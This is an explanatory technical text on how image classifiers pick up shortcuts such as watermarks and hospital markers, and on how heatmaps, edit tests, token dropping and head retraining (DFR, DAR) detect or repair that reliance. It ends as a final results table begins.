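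$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.81 - 0.09) = 0.86 .$$

This roughly matches the 0.866 that a ResNet-50 trained on unmarked X-rays achieved from the anatomy. A symbol that appears alone is even stronger evidence. An image with one finding gets one symbol if the symbols are correct and four if they are wrong, so a lone symbol is misleading only on an image that shows the other four findings.

For each finding, Palepu and Beam made a helpful test set, with the finding's symbol on every positive image, and a misleading one, with the symbol on every negative image. They compared ordinary supervised training with CLIP-style training, which matches X-rays to their written reports. CLIP-style training used no labels, so the network classified an image by comparing it with reports of each finding. The table gives the average AUROC over the five findings.

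| Training | Unmarked test | Helpful symbol | Misleading symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no symbols | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| Supervised, symbols | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Images and text, no symbols | 0.749 | 0.765 | 0.737 |
| Images and text, symbols | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| Supervised, symbols, then fine-tuned | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Images and text, symbols, then fine-tuned | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

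The supervised network trained on marked images ranked nearly every pair wrongly when the symbol was misleading. On unmarked images from a hospital outside its training data, however, it did as well as the network trained without symbols. It had also learned to use the anatomy, but the symbol overrode this when present. Testing only on unmarked images from a new hospital would not have revealed the network's reliance on the symbol.

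Training with text reduced the reliance on symbols but did not remove it. The average was 0.165, but individual findings ranged from 0.036 for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) to 0.356 for an enlarged heart, so a tester who checked only one finding could easily misjudge the others.

The last two rows show the networks after further training on unmarked images, 1% of CheXpert's training set. The supervised network kept the shortcut, while the one trained with text lost much of it. This difference may come partly from the last layer. The supervised network kept its old head, and training on unmarked images does not change the weight of a channel that detects only the symbol. The network trained with text received a new head with no learned link between the symbol and a finding. Giving both networks a new head would have made the comparison fairer.

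### Testing at an unseen hospital

Developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing. In medicine they split the data by patient, as Zech et al. and DeGrave et al. did, so that a network cannot score well by recognizing patients from the training set. But a hospital's markers appear on many patients' X-rays, so with a random split they predict the diagnosis in the test set too, as the source tag did for horses in PASCAL VOC.

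Data from a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, portable X-rays showed pneumonia in 41.1% of inpatients and 32.8% of emergency patients. A network identified the correct department for all 6,254 test images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colours and distinctive text. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Detecting a network that used the department's text would require a score for each department, because neither a random split nor a separate score for the hospital would reveal it.

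The link between marker and diagnosis is usually different or absent at a new hospital, so a classifier that relies on the marker can score lower there. The evaluation must cover each finding separately and include the decision threshold. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), the average AUROC of a DenseNet-121 trained on NIH X-rays fell only from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 on CheXpert, but its sensitivity (recall) for edema, or fluid in the lungs, fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, or one of 121 cases.

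The network still ranked X-rays with edema above most of the others, with an AUROC above 0.82, but its scores had dropped below the threshold chosen at the NIH. Losing a familiar marker could cause this, as it did in the invented zebra example. But Chapagai and colleagues did not trace the cause, and different scanners or patients could also shift the scores. Sensitivity rose for some findings, so an average across findings would hide part of the change.

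A classifier can rely on a shortcut and still do well at a new hospital, because some cues are common to many hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier DenseNet-121 that detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with a drain and 0.770 on images without one. Other hospitals use drains too, so the network could do well on their images and still miss patients who have not been treated yet, who most need a diagnosis.

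### Whether current models still use such marks

Neural networks can identify which collection a chest X-ray came from even when most markers are hidden. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to tell four large public collections apart after cropping each image to the lungs and covering the top corners, where most markers are. ResNet-50 still scored 99.3% on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 99.0% when only the lungs and heart were visible and 88.6% from the outlines of organs and bones alone. AlexNet, which does not use average pooling, reached 97.8% on the cropped images. These networks were trained to identify the source, however, and a network trained for diagnosis may not learn to do so.

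Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, also identified the source of X-rays almost perfectly, and named text markers among the likely shortcuts. They trained seven types of network on each of four collections and tested them on the others. A DenseNet-161 trained on NIH X-rays had an AUROC of 0.921 on NIH X-rays but 0.516 on CheXpert, barely better than guessing. Chapagai and colleagues found a much higher AUROC of 0.824 for a similar network and the same two sources. The two studies covered different medical findings, and only Chapagai and colleagues had radiologists' labels for the CheXpert images. Such a large disagreement suggests that shortcuts are not the only reason for the drop on CheXpert.

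The clearest recent evidence about printed text comes from a simpler task, recognising whether the X-rays passed through the patient from the front or from the back. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that a network trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when the text was removed. Networks trained on images without text did well regardless of how the text had been removed.

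The evidence is weaker for diagnosis. Pedersen and colleagues studied MedCLIP, a medical model trained on images and text, by attaching small classifiers with average pooling to the layers of its ResNet-50. In one Spanish collection, X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners have an "R" in the corner. Only 0.08% of those in the training set showed pneumothorax, compared with 0.64% of those from the other manufacturer. The classifiers' confidence rose in early layers, a pattern that earlier work had linked to cues spread over the whole image, such as scanner noise. But the test set had only four cases of pneumothorax with the "R", and Pedersen and colleagues could not determine whether the marker or the noise was responsible.

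Large general-purpose models can also rely on signs of treatment. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that "wiring" was among the concepts one such model used most to separate normal from abnormal CheXpert images. The images that best matched this concept showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which indicate that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. None of these studies tested a current diagnostic model by swapping markers between X-rays, so it is unclear how much a printed letter can still change a diagnosis.

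## Whether maps of the evidence show that a watermark was used

A network that ends in global average pooling and a linear head provides a map of its evidence, the class-score map, which holds each cell's scores for every class before averaging. Computing this map requires no retraining.

Karjauv made such maps for five pretrained ImageNet classifiers, all with a final grid of 7 by 7 cells. ImageNet's validation photographs come with boxes around the object. Karjauv used these to compare cells on the object with cells in the background, then covered the boxed areas and ran the networks again. The table gives overall accuracy and the percentage of images in which the right class scores highest in at least one cell of the kind named.

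| Network | Overall accuracy | Cell on the object | Background cell | Background cell, object covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 78.4 | 93.7 | 55.3 | 24.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 94.3 | 34.5 | 28.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.7 | 94.7 | 55.2 | 34.7 |
| Swin-B | 83.1 | 94.2 | 89.2 | 35.8 |
| MaxViT-B | 84.7 | 94.8 | 90.3 | 37.9 |

ResNet-50 ranks the correct class first in at least one cell on the object in 94.3% of images, although it classifies only 80.3% of the images correctly. The correct class ranks first in only 33.7% of the cells on the object.

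A test with artificial images shows more clearly what the maps can do. Karjauv trained a ResNet-18 on drawings of three to five geometric symbols, where each label gave only one of the symbols, picked at random. The network could only guess which one, so its accuracy was about 26%. Yet in 94% of the cells on a symbol, the top class was a symbol in that cell. The map located the symbols even though the labels gave no positions.

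### Exact sums and coarse places

The local logits average exactly to the image's logit, so a tester can calculate what any group of cells contributed. If seven of the map's 49 cells lie over a watermark and their "carton" logits add up to 140, they contribute 140/49 ≈ 2.9 to the image's "carton" logit.

The uncertainty is about which part of the image each cell represents. In a standard photograph, each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so a thin line of text shares its cells with whatever is beneath it. A cell's receptive field is much wider than that square. Karjauv used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to trace one cell's score back to the pixels, and the result showed the overlap between neighbouring cells.

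A map for one class can also mislead because only differences between logits affect the prediction. Suppose a cell has a logit of 9 for "carton" and 10 for "goldfish". The cell looks bright on a carton heatmap, yet it shifts the prediction from "carton" toward "goldfish". A tester should therefore compare the maps of the competing classes.

ImageNet has no background class, so a classifier trained on it labels even a cell over empty sky as some object. Karjauv tried to filter out such cells with a threshold. In one setting for ConvNeXt-B, this lowered the share of images with the right class in the background from 55.2% to 45.4%, but it also lowered accuracy in the cells on the object from 58.3% to 54.1%.

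The exact sum depends on the linear head. When Karjauv replaced a ResNet-18's linear head with a three-layer one, overall accuracy rose slightly, from 70.5% to 71.4%, but the map got much worse, with accuracy in the cells on the object falling from 52.8% to 16.3%. This is possibly because the larger head responds to combinations of features that come together only after the pooling.

For networks without a GAP head, many people use *Grad-CAM*. It gives each channel a single weight, the average effect of its cells on the class's logit:

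$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial f_k(i,j)} .$$

Grad-CAM weights each channel by the average gradient of the class logit over the channel's cells, adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero. In a GAP network, the gradient is $w_{ck}/HW$ at every cell of a channel, so averaging loses nothing and the result is a rescaled class-score map without the constant and the negative values. A flattened head has different weights for different cells. Suppose a channel has two cells that both respond with 5, and the head gives them weights of 1 and 0. Only the first cell contributes to the logit, but Grad-CAM averages the weights to 0.5 and gives both cells a score of 2.5.

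Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, showed in practice that these maps can highlight parts of an image that the network cannot use. They trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet and permanently disabled the weights from the lower rows of its final grid, so that the bottom 54 pixels of each image, 24% of its area, could not influence the output. Copyright lines often appear in this part of a photograph. The network still reached 87.0% top-5 accuracy, but Grad-CAM and several related methods highlighted objects in the unused strip.

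In transformers, attention layers pass information between positions, so by the last layer a cell over grass can hold evidence about the dog next to it. This probably explains why the right class appears in the background of Swin's and MaxViT's maps for about 90% of images, and why that figure drops by more than 50 points when Karjauv covers the object, compared with only six in ResNet-50. The cell scores in these models still add up exactly to the class score, but a watermark in one corner could raise the scores of cells far from it, including those over the object.

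### What covering the object can reveal

If "horse" still has the highest score in some cell after the tester has covered the horse, the network is responding to something else in the picture. Calculating the last column of the table separately for each class could therefore flag a watermark. ResNet-50's figure is 28.7% across all classes, so a class with a much higher figure is worth checking.

Karjauv found several such classes. "Web site" has a rate of 100% in all five networks. "Basketball" has a rate of 96% in Swin and 98% in MaxViT, apparently because of the players and the court. The rate is equally high for "bearskin", a tall fur hat, apparently because of the uniforms. None of these involves a watermark. The rate alone isn't enough to distinguish a watermark from ordinary context, so the tester has to see which cells are responsible. A source tag would show up as the same small area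 near the edge in many pictures.

The rate is also a blunt instrument for a cue that covers only part of a class. Suppose a fifth of the horse photographs have a tag outside the box, as in PASCAL VOC, and the network finds "horse" in every tag. If the other pictures have the average rate, the rate for the class would be

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.287 \approx 43\% .$$

With 50 test images, a rate near 29% has a standard error of about six points. A tag of this kind would raise the rate by little more than two standard errors, and many of the 1,000 classes would differ from the average by that much for other reasons.

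Watermarks that lie on the object escape the test altogether, because the cover hides both. This applies to the Chinese text on cartons.

Covering the object is also an unnatural change to a photograph, and a convolutional network cannot exclude the covered area from its computation. In some classes, the correct class appeared in the background more often after Karjauv covered the object. In ResNet-50, the rate rose from 33.3% to 71.8% for the jacamar, a tropical bird, and from 33.3% to 66.7% for the garden spider.

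Karjauv used one photograph to test whether ResNet-50 recognises garden spiders by their webs. In the original, the network labelled cells on the web "spider web" and cells on the animal "garden spider". When a patch covered the spider, some of the web cells changed to "garden spider". Karjauv then used an image generator to remove the spider and fill in the web behind it, and the web cells stayed "spider web". Adding the same patch to this spiderless picture changed some of them to "garden spider" again, whatever the patch's colour. So the patch, not the web alone, caused the change in this picture. Why a blank patch has this effect remains unexplained.

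Such effects are common. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small squares of ImageNet photographs and found that ResNet-50 increasingly responded to the pattern of squares. With a quarter of the image covered, most of its predictions had little to do with the picture. With half covered, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A tester who covers part of a carton photograph and still gets "carton" may therefore be measuring the effect of the cover.

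Changing the fill colour does not solve the problem. LIME explains a prediction by hiding parts of the image and recording how the prediction changes, and Jain and colleagues ran it with eight colours covering the hidden parts. For ResNet-50, explanations made with different colours agreed hardly more than random ones. Training the network on partly covered images reduced the bias, but any test then applies to the retrained network, not the original.

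The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that replacing pixels with a fixed value does not necessarily remove information. A cover cut to the outline of a horse, for example, still shows the horse's shape. The boxes in Karjauv's ImageNet test hide the outline but still reveal the object's size and proportions. A sensible control is to place a cover of the same size on pictures of other classes and count how often the classifier predicts the suspected class.

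### Bright marks in networks that don't depend on them

The case for heatmaps in this field relies heavily on the example of a copyright tag on horse images. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that, in the extreme case, explaining a single test image can expose a classifier's misbehaviour, such as its focus on this tag. This assumes that the heatmap would have been dark over the tag if the classifier had not used it.

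Clark and colleagues tested that assumption with their cat and dog networks. They had trained some with the logo mostly on dogs, some with the logo on half the images in each class, and some without the logo. The logo was correlated with the label only in the first condition. They made attribution maps for two versions of every test image, one with the logo and one without.

They used five methods with default settings: Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP. One of the LRP versions had the same settings as the one that Lapuschkin and colleagues applied to their deep network. To compare the maps, Clark and colleagues ignored the sign of the attributions and calculated

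$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{mean importance of the pixels under the logo}}{\text{mean importance of all pixels}} .$$

Relative importance on the watermark (RIW) was around 1 in all three conditions when the logo was absent, so the area where it would appear was no more important than the rest of the picture. With the logo, RIW was around 2 in all three conditions. The logo covers 12% of the pixels, so it received roughly 24% of the importance, even in networks trained without it.

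The table gives the effect sizes for the first two conditions, as the percentage of the variation in RIW that each factor explains ($R^2$). For comparison, the table also includes the output of a simple edge detector and the brightness of the image itself, two "maps" that involve no network.

| Map | Whether the test image has the logo | Whether the logo informed the label in training |
|---|---|---|
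| Deconvolution | 61 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 70 | 2 |
| Gradient SHAP | 68 | 2 |
| LRP-ε | 70 | 3 |
| LRP-αβ | 67 | 3 |
| Edge detector | 39 | 0 |
| Image brightness | 51 | 0 |

A useful map of a network that relies on the logo should change when the logo appears, so the large numbers in the middle column are not a problem in themselves. The problem is that, as the last column shows, networks that had learned to link the logo with dogs produced nearly the same maps as networks that had no reason to do so. The difference was statistically significant, with slightly higher values where the logo informed the label, but a person looking at one heatmap could not detect it.

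Part of the attribution in the second condition may be legitimate. A translucent logo changes how the fur beneath it looks, and a network can use the logo's pixels to infer the fur's original appearance without treating the logo as a sign of either animal. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a *suppressor*. This can't explain the third condition, because those networks had no opportunity to learn to correct for a logo. Their maps still gave it the highest importance of all.

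Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly follow *salience*, meaning how much a feature stands out in the test image. They repeated the experiment with the colour values inverted, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them about as well. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the logo's area received less importance when the logo was present than when it was absent, and Integrated Gradients gave the same result in the first two conditions. One likely reason is that these methods multiply a pixel's value by some measure of its effect, so a pixel with a value near zero can receive little attribution. This can't fully explain the result, because LRP-αβ also uses the pixel values and still highlighted the logo.

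A second experiment replaced the logo with overall brightness. The networks distinguished animals from vehicles, and in one condition half of the animals were darker and half of the vehicles lighter than normal. Four of the five methods, all but deconvolution, gave the brightness channel more importance in lighter pictures and less in darker ones, whether or not brightness was related to the label.

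The consequence for a bright watermark on a heatmap follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{relies} \mid \text{bright})}{P(\text{does not} \mid \text{bright})} = \frac{P(\text{relies})}{P(\text{does not})} \times \frac{P(\text{bright} \mid \text{relies})}{P(\text{bright} \mid \text{does not})} .$$

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a network relies on a watermark. If the watermark would be bright in the maps of 90% of networks that rely on it and 80% of those that don't, seeing a bright watermark raises the probability to only 11%. The numbers are invented, but a bright watermark is very weak evidence if it would also be bright for nearly all networks that don't rely on it, as in this experiment.

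Clark and colleagues did not use GAP networks or test class-score maps. In the small GAP network from the worked example, a mark that appeared equally often on both classes would get a weight of zero, so the class-score map would show nothing at the mark. Real channels respond to several things at once, so the map of a real GAP network may be less clean. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with such a network to find out. The networks in the study's first condition also relied only partly on the logo, and complete reliance might produce a more distinctive map.

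### Cues that the user does not suspect

A heatmap would be most useful to someone who doesn't know a watermark is there. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They linked one class to a planted cue, either a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

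To be sure which networks relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network did not already assign to the linked class $j$ and counted how many changed to that class:

$$S = P(\text{prediction with cue} = j \mid \text{prediction without cue} \neq j) .$$

They called a network "spurious" if $S$ was above 0.85 and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. These are extreme groups. ResNet-50 still classifies 49.4% of ImageNet's validation images correctly with the Chinese text added, so the text can change the prediction to "carton" for at most about half of them. Its dependence on the text would be too weak for the "spurious" group, and probably harder to see on a map.

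Adebayo and colleagues then measured how closely each attribution map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the cue, on a scale where identical maps score 1 and unrelated images score near 0. The table shows the results for the tag, averaged over four attribution methods. All the test images had the tag.

| Task | Networks that rely on the tag | Normal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Age group from hand X-rays | 0.70 | 0.54 |
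| Arthritis from knee X-rays | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Dog breeds | 0.79 | 0.77 |

For dogs, the two kinds of network are almost impossible to tell apart. This agrees with Clark and colleagues' result, although the two studies share only one attribution method, Integrated Gradients. The maps highlighted the tag when a network relied on it, but they also gave many false alarms. For the blurred background, the maps showed no clear sign of the cue even when a network relied on it.

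Telling whether a network used the tag is even harder when the test images don't contain it, since a map can't highlight something that is not in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two kinds of network on such images and concluded that the maps would not alert a user. For three of the four methods, the maps from the two kinds of network were not very similar, with similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.42. But a user with only one network cannot make this comparison, and even a visible difference would not point to a tag.

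*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more positive conclusion, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It too compares explanations from networks trained with and without the cue. This is a reasonable way to rank methods, but in practice anyone who could train a network without the cue would already know what to remove.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw heatmaps, some saw other kinds of explanation and some saw only the predictions. The researchers did not tell participants about the possible cues in half of the conditions.

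Participants who did not know about the cues gave the faulty classifiers a median rating of 3 with any explanation and 4 without one. The explanations made them a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. When participants were told about the cues, the median stayed the same for heatmaps and fell to 2 only with TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as "tag". TCAV thus worked best, and it requires the user to state a suspicion and test it.

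### Removing one piece of the image at a time

A vision transformer can avoid the problem with covers. It turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers called a *token*, and it can process the image with some tokens missing. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer kept making sensible predictions when they dropped some of its tokens, whereas ResNet-50 did not when they blacked out squares of the image.

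*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* turns this into a search for shortcuts. The model, ViT-B/16, uses 196 tokens of 16 by 16 pixels. The method drops one token at a time and records how far the probability of the correct class falls:

$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k} .$$

It then divides the largest drop outside the object's box by the largest drop inside it. If removing the most important token outside the box lowers the probability by 0.06 and removing the most important one inside lowers it by 0.03, the score is 2. A score above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box. Because the method removes parts of the input, it does not matter how attention later spreads the evidence over the grid.

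On ImageNet photographs that all three tested versions of the model classified correctly, the average score was 0.64 for ordinary supervised training, 0.68 for MAE and 0.35 for DINO, another method that learns from images without labels. The same architecture can depend on surroundings to very different degrees. Some high-scoring images had watermarks, and in those the influential tokens were over the text. Among misclassified images, the "Granny Smith" class had the fourth-highest average score in the supervised model. Other researchers linked this apple class to the iStockphoto watermark, but the paper does not say whether that watermark is the cause.

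Most high scores have more ordinary explanations. "Space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" have the highest scores among correctly classified images, because the object is tiny or, for the space bar, because the box excludes most of the keyboard. A low score can also mislead. The watermark in carton images lies inside the box, so a network that depended on it entirely could still get a low score.

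Dropping single tokens also underestimates a cue that covers many of them. The text in ImageNet-W, the watermarked test set, has an area of about 30 tokens. When one is dropped, the model may be just as confident with the other 29, and the method would record almost no effect. Dropping all the tokens under the text together would be a better test, but the tester would have to suspect the text first.

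The scores have not yet been checked against known shortcuts. Instead, the paper compares them, on 4,375 images, with a second score based on adding noise to the object or to its surroundings. The two scores fell on the same side of 1 for 60% to 80% of images, depending on the model and the version of the score. This agreement is modest, since two scores can often agree just because both are usually below 1. Scores based on Grad-CAM correlated only weakly with the token scores, with coefficients of at most 0.33. A set of images with planted watermarks would allow a more direct test.

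### Using a map to choose the edit

A reasonable reply to these objections is to use maps to find possible cues and edited images to test them. Salience does little harm at the first stage, because a false alarm only takes time to check. Editing can measure the effect of a tag very well, but only if someone has already noticed the tag. Even the studies that criticise heatmaps depend on this division of work. Adebayo and colleagues sorted their networks by adding the cue, and Clark and colleagues confirmed the shortcut by changing which test images had the logo.

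In a GAP network the tester can combine the two. The class-score maps of the clean and the watermarked image differ by an amount that adds up exactly to the change in the logit:

$$z_c^{\text{marked}} - z_c^{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\Big(z_c^{\text{marked}}(i,j) - z_c^{\text{clean}}(i,j)\Big).$$

Suppose adding text across one row of seven cells raises the "carton" logit by 28 in each of them and lowers the "goldfish" logit by 7. Averaged over all 49 cells, "carton" gains 28 × 7/49 = 4 and "goldfish" loses 1. If "goldfish" was ahead by 4.5, the prediction changes to "carton". Four fifths of the shift comes from added evidence for "carton" and one fifth from lost evidence for "goldfish". Comparing the predictions with and without the text shows that it changed the answer, and the maps separate the effect of the shortcut from the effect of covering part of the fish. The cells'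 wide receptive fields don't affect the totals, which include changes anywhere on the grid.

The evidence about the horse tag in PASCAL VOC is strong by this standard. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag through a heatmap, but their case that the Fisher vector model used it rests on what happened when they removed it from a horse picture and added it to a picture of a sports car. Their maps also allow a useful comparison with a deep network. Averaged over the class, the Fisher model's relevance was concentrated in the bottom left corner, where the tag is, while the deep network's lay around the centre. Both models received the same photographs, so the tag's visibility alone can't explain the difference, although the different LRP rules and image sizes may have contributed.

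The evidence that deep networks use the horse tag is weaker. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained a VGG-16 on the same collection and computed a range of LRP maps to show how certain the explanation was. The tag had high relevance even in the map for the 5th percentile, which the paper takes as confirmation that the classifier relied on it. The range of maps makes it unlikely that the result was a fluke of one calculation, but the tag could have high relevance in every map just because it is visually salient. The evidence is stronger for the one-class network of Liznerski and colleagues, which averages local scores, so the highlighted cells do contribute to the total. In both cases, removing the tag from the test pictures and measuring the change in score would be a better test.

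In photographs of cartons, a 7 by 7 grid can't separate the watermark text from the box beneath it. Maps of the validation photographs couldn't have revealed the text either, because those photographs don't have it. Maps helped only when researchers applied SpRAy to the training photographs.

Adding the watermark text let ResNet-50 recognise 20 more cartons, which showed that the network used the watermark. Adding Latin letters, which are also conspicuous, let it recognise only two more. Salience doesn't explain this difference, since a network that merely noticed writing would have reacted to both scripts in the same way. The test also measures the size of the effect, which a heatmap doesn't.

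A person browsing the training set would suspect some spurious cues without any map, such as the web addresses and time stamps in the corner of many carton photographs. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* considers it unlikely that networks use these, because the usual preparation of ImageNet pictures crops each one to its centre and cuts that corner off.

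## Separating the object from the cue after training

When a test shows that a classifier relies on a watermark, the developer can train a new network on better images or try to repair the existing one. Repair takes less work, and it can succeed because a network that has learned a cue has often learned the object too. Chew and Wang examined how well repairs work in networks with global average pooling, using images in which the object and the cue never overlap.

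In these images, called Dominoes, the top half is a handwritten digit and the bottom half is a small photograph from CIFAR-10. The label names what the photograph shows. In the training set, each of the ten classes usually appears with its own digit. For example, 4,180 aeroplanes appear with a 0, and 24 appear with each of the other nine digits. A classifier that used only the digit would get 95% of the training images right.

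### Measuring the effect of each half

To find out how much a network depends on each half, Chew and Wang replace one half with the same half of another image and measure how far the output $f$ moves. The effect of the photograph is

$$E_{\text{core}} = \sum_c \big|f_c(\text{original}) - f_c(\text{photograph replaced})\big| ,$$

and the effect of the digit, $E_{\text{spu}}$, is the same sum with the digit replaced. The *Core Effect Percentage* (CEP) is the photograph's share of the two effects, averaged over many images:

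$$\text{CEP} = 100\% \times \text{mean of } \frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}} + E_{\text{spu}}} .$$

Suppose a network gives an image the logits 5 for "aeroplane" and 1 for "ship". Replacing the photograph changes the logits to 2 and 2, a total change of 3 + 1 = 4. Replacing the digit instead changes them to 4 and 2, a total change of 1 + 1 = 2. The CEP for this image is 4/(4 + 2), or 67%. The network still predicts "aeroplane" after the digit changes, so the CEP can detect an influence of the digit that accuracy would miss.

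A ResNet-18 trained on images with no link between digit and label had a CEP of 95.6%. This is a more realistic target than 100% because even an irrelevant digit slightly disturbs the output. After ordinary training on Dominoes, the CEP was 69.9%.

### How averaging mixes the two halves

Chew and Wang made the same calculation for each of the network's 512 final feature maps. Many maps had a CEP near 50%, meaning the channel responded to both the digit and the photograph. But individual cells within a map often had values close to 0% or 100%, so the channel responded to the digit in some positions and to the photograph in others. GAP then averaged all the positions into one number.

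The cells separate cleanly partly because of how the Dominoes images are designed. The part of an image beneath a cell is nearly always all digit or all photograph.

A grid of two cells and two channels shows what the averaging does to a later repair. The top cell lies over the digit and the bottom cell over the photograph. Let $o$ be 1 if the photograph shows an aeroplane and 0 otherwise, and let $m$ be 1 if the digit is a 0 and 0 otherwise. Channel 1 responds with 4 to an aeroplane in the bottom cell and with 4 to the digit in the top cell. Channel 2 responds to each with 2. The pooled features are

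$$p_1 = \frac{4o + 4m}{2} = 2o + 2m, \qquad p_2 = \frac{2o + 2m}{2} = o + m ,$$

and a head with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ gives

$$w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 = (2w_1 + w_2)(o + m) .$$

Whatever the weights, the digit counts exactly as much as the aeroplane. The head can ignore the digit only by ignoring the aeroplane too.

If the channels mix the two in different proportions, the head has more options. Suppose channel 2 responds with 4 to the aeroplane and 2 to the digit, so that $p_2 = 2o + m$. Weights of −1 and 2 now cancel the digit:

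$$-(2o + 2m) + 2(2o + m) = 2o .$$

Cancelling the digit makes the aeroplane harder to distinguish from noise when the responses vary from image to image. If each pooled feature has independent noise of size $\sigma$, the weights that cancel the digit give the aeroplane a signal of 2 with noise of $\sqrt{5}\,\sigma \approx 2.2\sigma$. Weights of 1 and 1 would give it a signal of 4 with noise of only $1.4\sigma$. Cancelling the digit therefore reduces the signal-to-noise ratio to about a third of that value, and the best compromise keeps some of the digit's influence.

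A real network has hundreds of channels that mix the object and the cue in different proportions, so the arithmetic doesn't rule out a nearly complete repair. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the cue a new head can remove.

### Retraining only the head

*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) keeps the trained network up to the pooled features and retrains the linear head on a small balanced set, in which the cue does not predict the label. Chew and Wang used 1,000 images to fit the head's 5,130 weights and biases. If all digits are equally common, that is about ten images for each of the 100 pairings of digit and class.

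DFR raised the CEP from 69.9% to 81.6%. Chew and Wang also tried two variants with more trainable parameters. Retraining the last convolutional layer along with the head raised the CEP to 85.7%, and adding a fully connected layer to the head raised it to 83.0%. Both were still well below the 95.6% of the network trained on data where the digit did not help predict the label.

### Retraining the pooling as well

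Chew and Wang's own method, *deep attention reweighting* (DAR), replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

$$p_k = \sum_{i,j} a_k(i,j)\, f_k(i,j) .$$

Under GAP, every weight $a_k(i,j)$ is $1/HW$. In DAR, a small attention module computes the weights separately for each image. It compares the responses in each cell with a learned vector, called a *query*, and scores how well they match. A softmax over the cells turns these scores into weights that add up to one.

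In the first two-channel example, suppose the query gives the cell over the photograph a score of 3 and the cell over the digit a score of 0. The softmax weights are $e^3/(e^3 + 1) = 0.95$ and 0.05, so the output of channel 1 is about $3.8o + 0.2m$. The digit contributes about a twentieth as much as the aeroplane, whereas no choice of head weights could separate the two after GAP. Equal scores would give the ordinary average.

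The full module adjusts several queries to the image before using them. It also computes separate sets of weights for different combinations of channels. It receives no information about each cell's position, so it can only recognise the digit by its appearance. The developer trains this module and a new head on the balanced images and keeps the convolutional layers fixed.

The table shows the CEP of the final predictions and the minority-group accuracy, which here means accuracy on test images whose digit belongs to another class. All figures are percentages.

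| Network | CEP | Minority-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with unrelated digits | 95.6 | – |
| Ordinary training | 69.9 | 67.5 |
| DFR | 81.6 | 75.6 |
| DFR, last convolutional layer retrained | 85.7 | – |
| DFR, extra fully connected layer | 83.0 | – |
| DAR | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| DAR trained to name the digit | 6.1 | – |

DAR nearly eliminates the digit's influence, but its accuracy is only 3.4 points higher than DFR's. One reason may be that the digit's remaining influence after DFR was often too weak to change the answer. Another is that neither method improves the convolutional layers. If these layers distinguish cats from dogs poorly, ignoring the digit won't help the network tell them apart.

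The last row shows that attention has no built-in bias toward the object. When Chew and Wang trained the same module to classify the digit, it almost completely ignored the photograph. The balanced images provide the protection, and attention makes better use of them.

Dominoes is also unusually easy for a method that selects positions. The digit always fills the top half of the image, so a developer who knew about it could crop it out.

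### Results on less tidy images

Chew and Wang compared nine methods on six datasets. Several of the methods need to know which training images contain the cue, including *group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO). It sorts the training images into groups by class and cue, and minimises the loss $L_g$ of the worst group instead of the average loss:

$$\min_f \; \max_g \; L_g(f) .$$

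In practice, the method trains on all groups at once and counts those with a high loss more heavily. This can fail when a large network memorises the few images in a small group. Delzer and Bender explain that group DRO therefore needs strong limits on the size of the network's weights, or training that stops early. One version also adds a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ images, where $C$ is a constant that the developer chooses. This term is 13 times as large for the Dominoes groups of 24 images as for the groups of 4,180.

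The table gives minority-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

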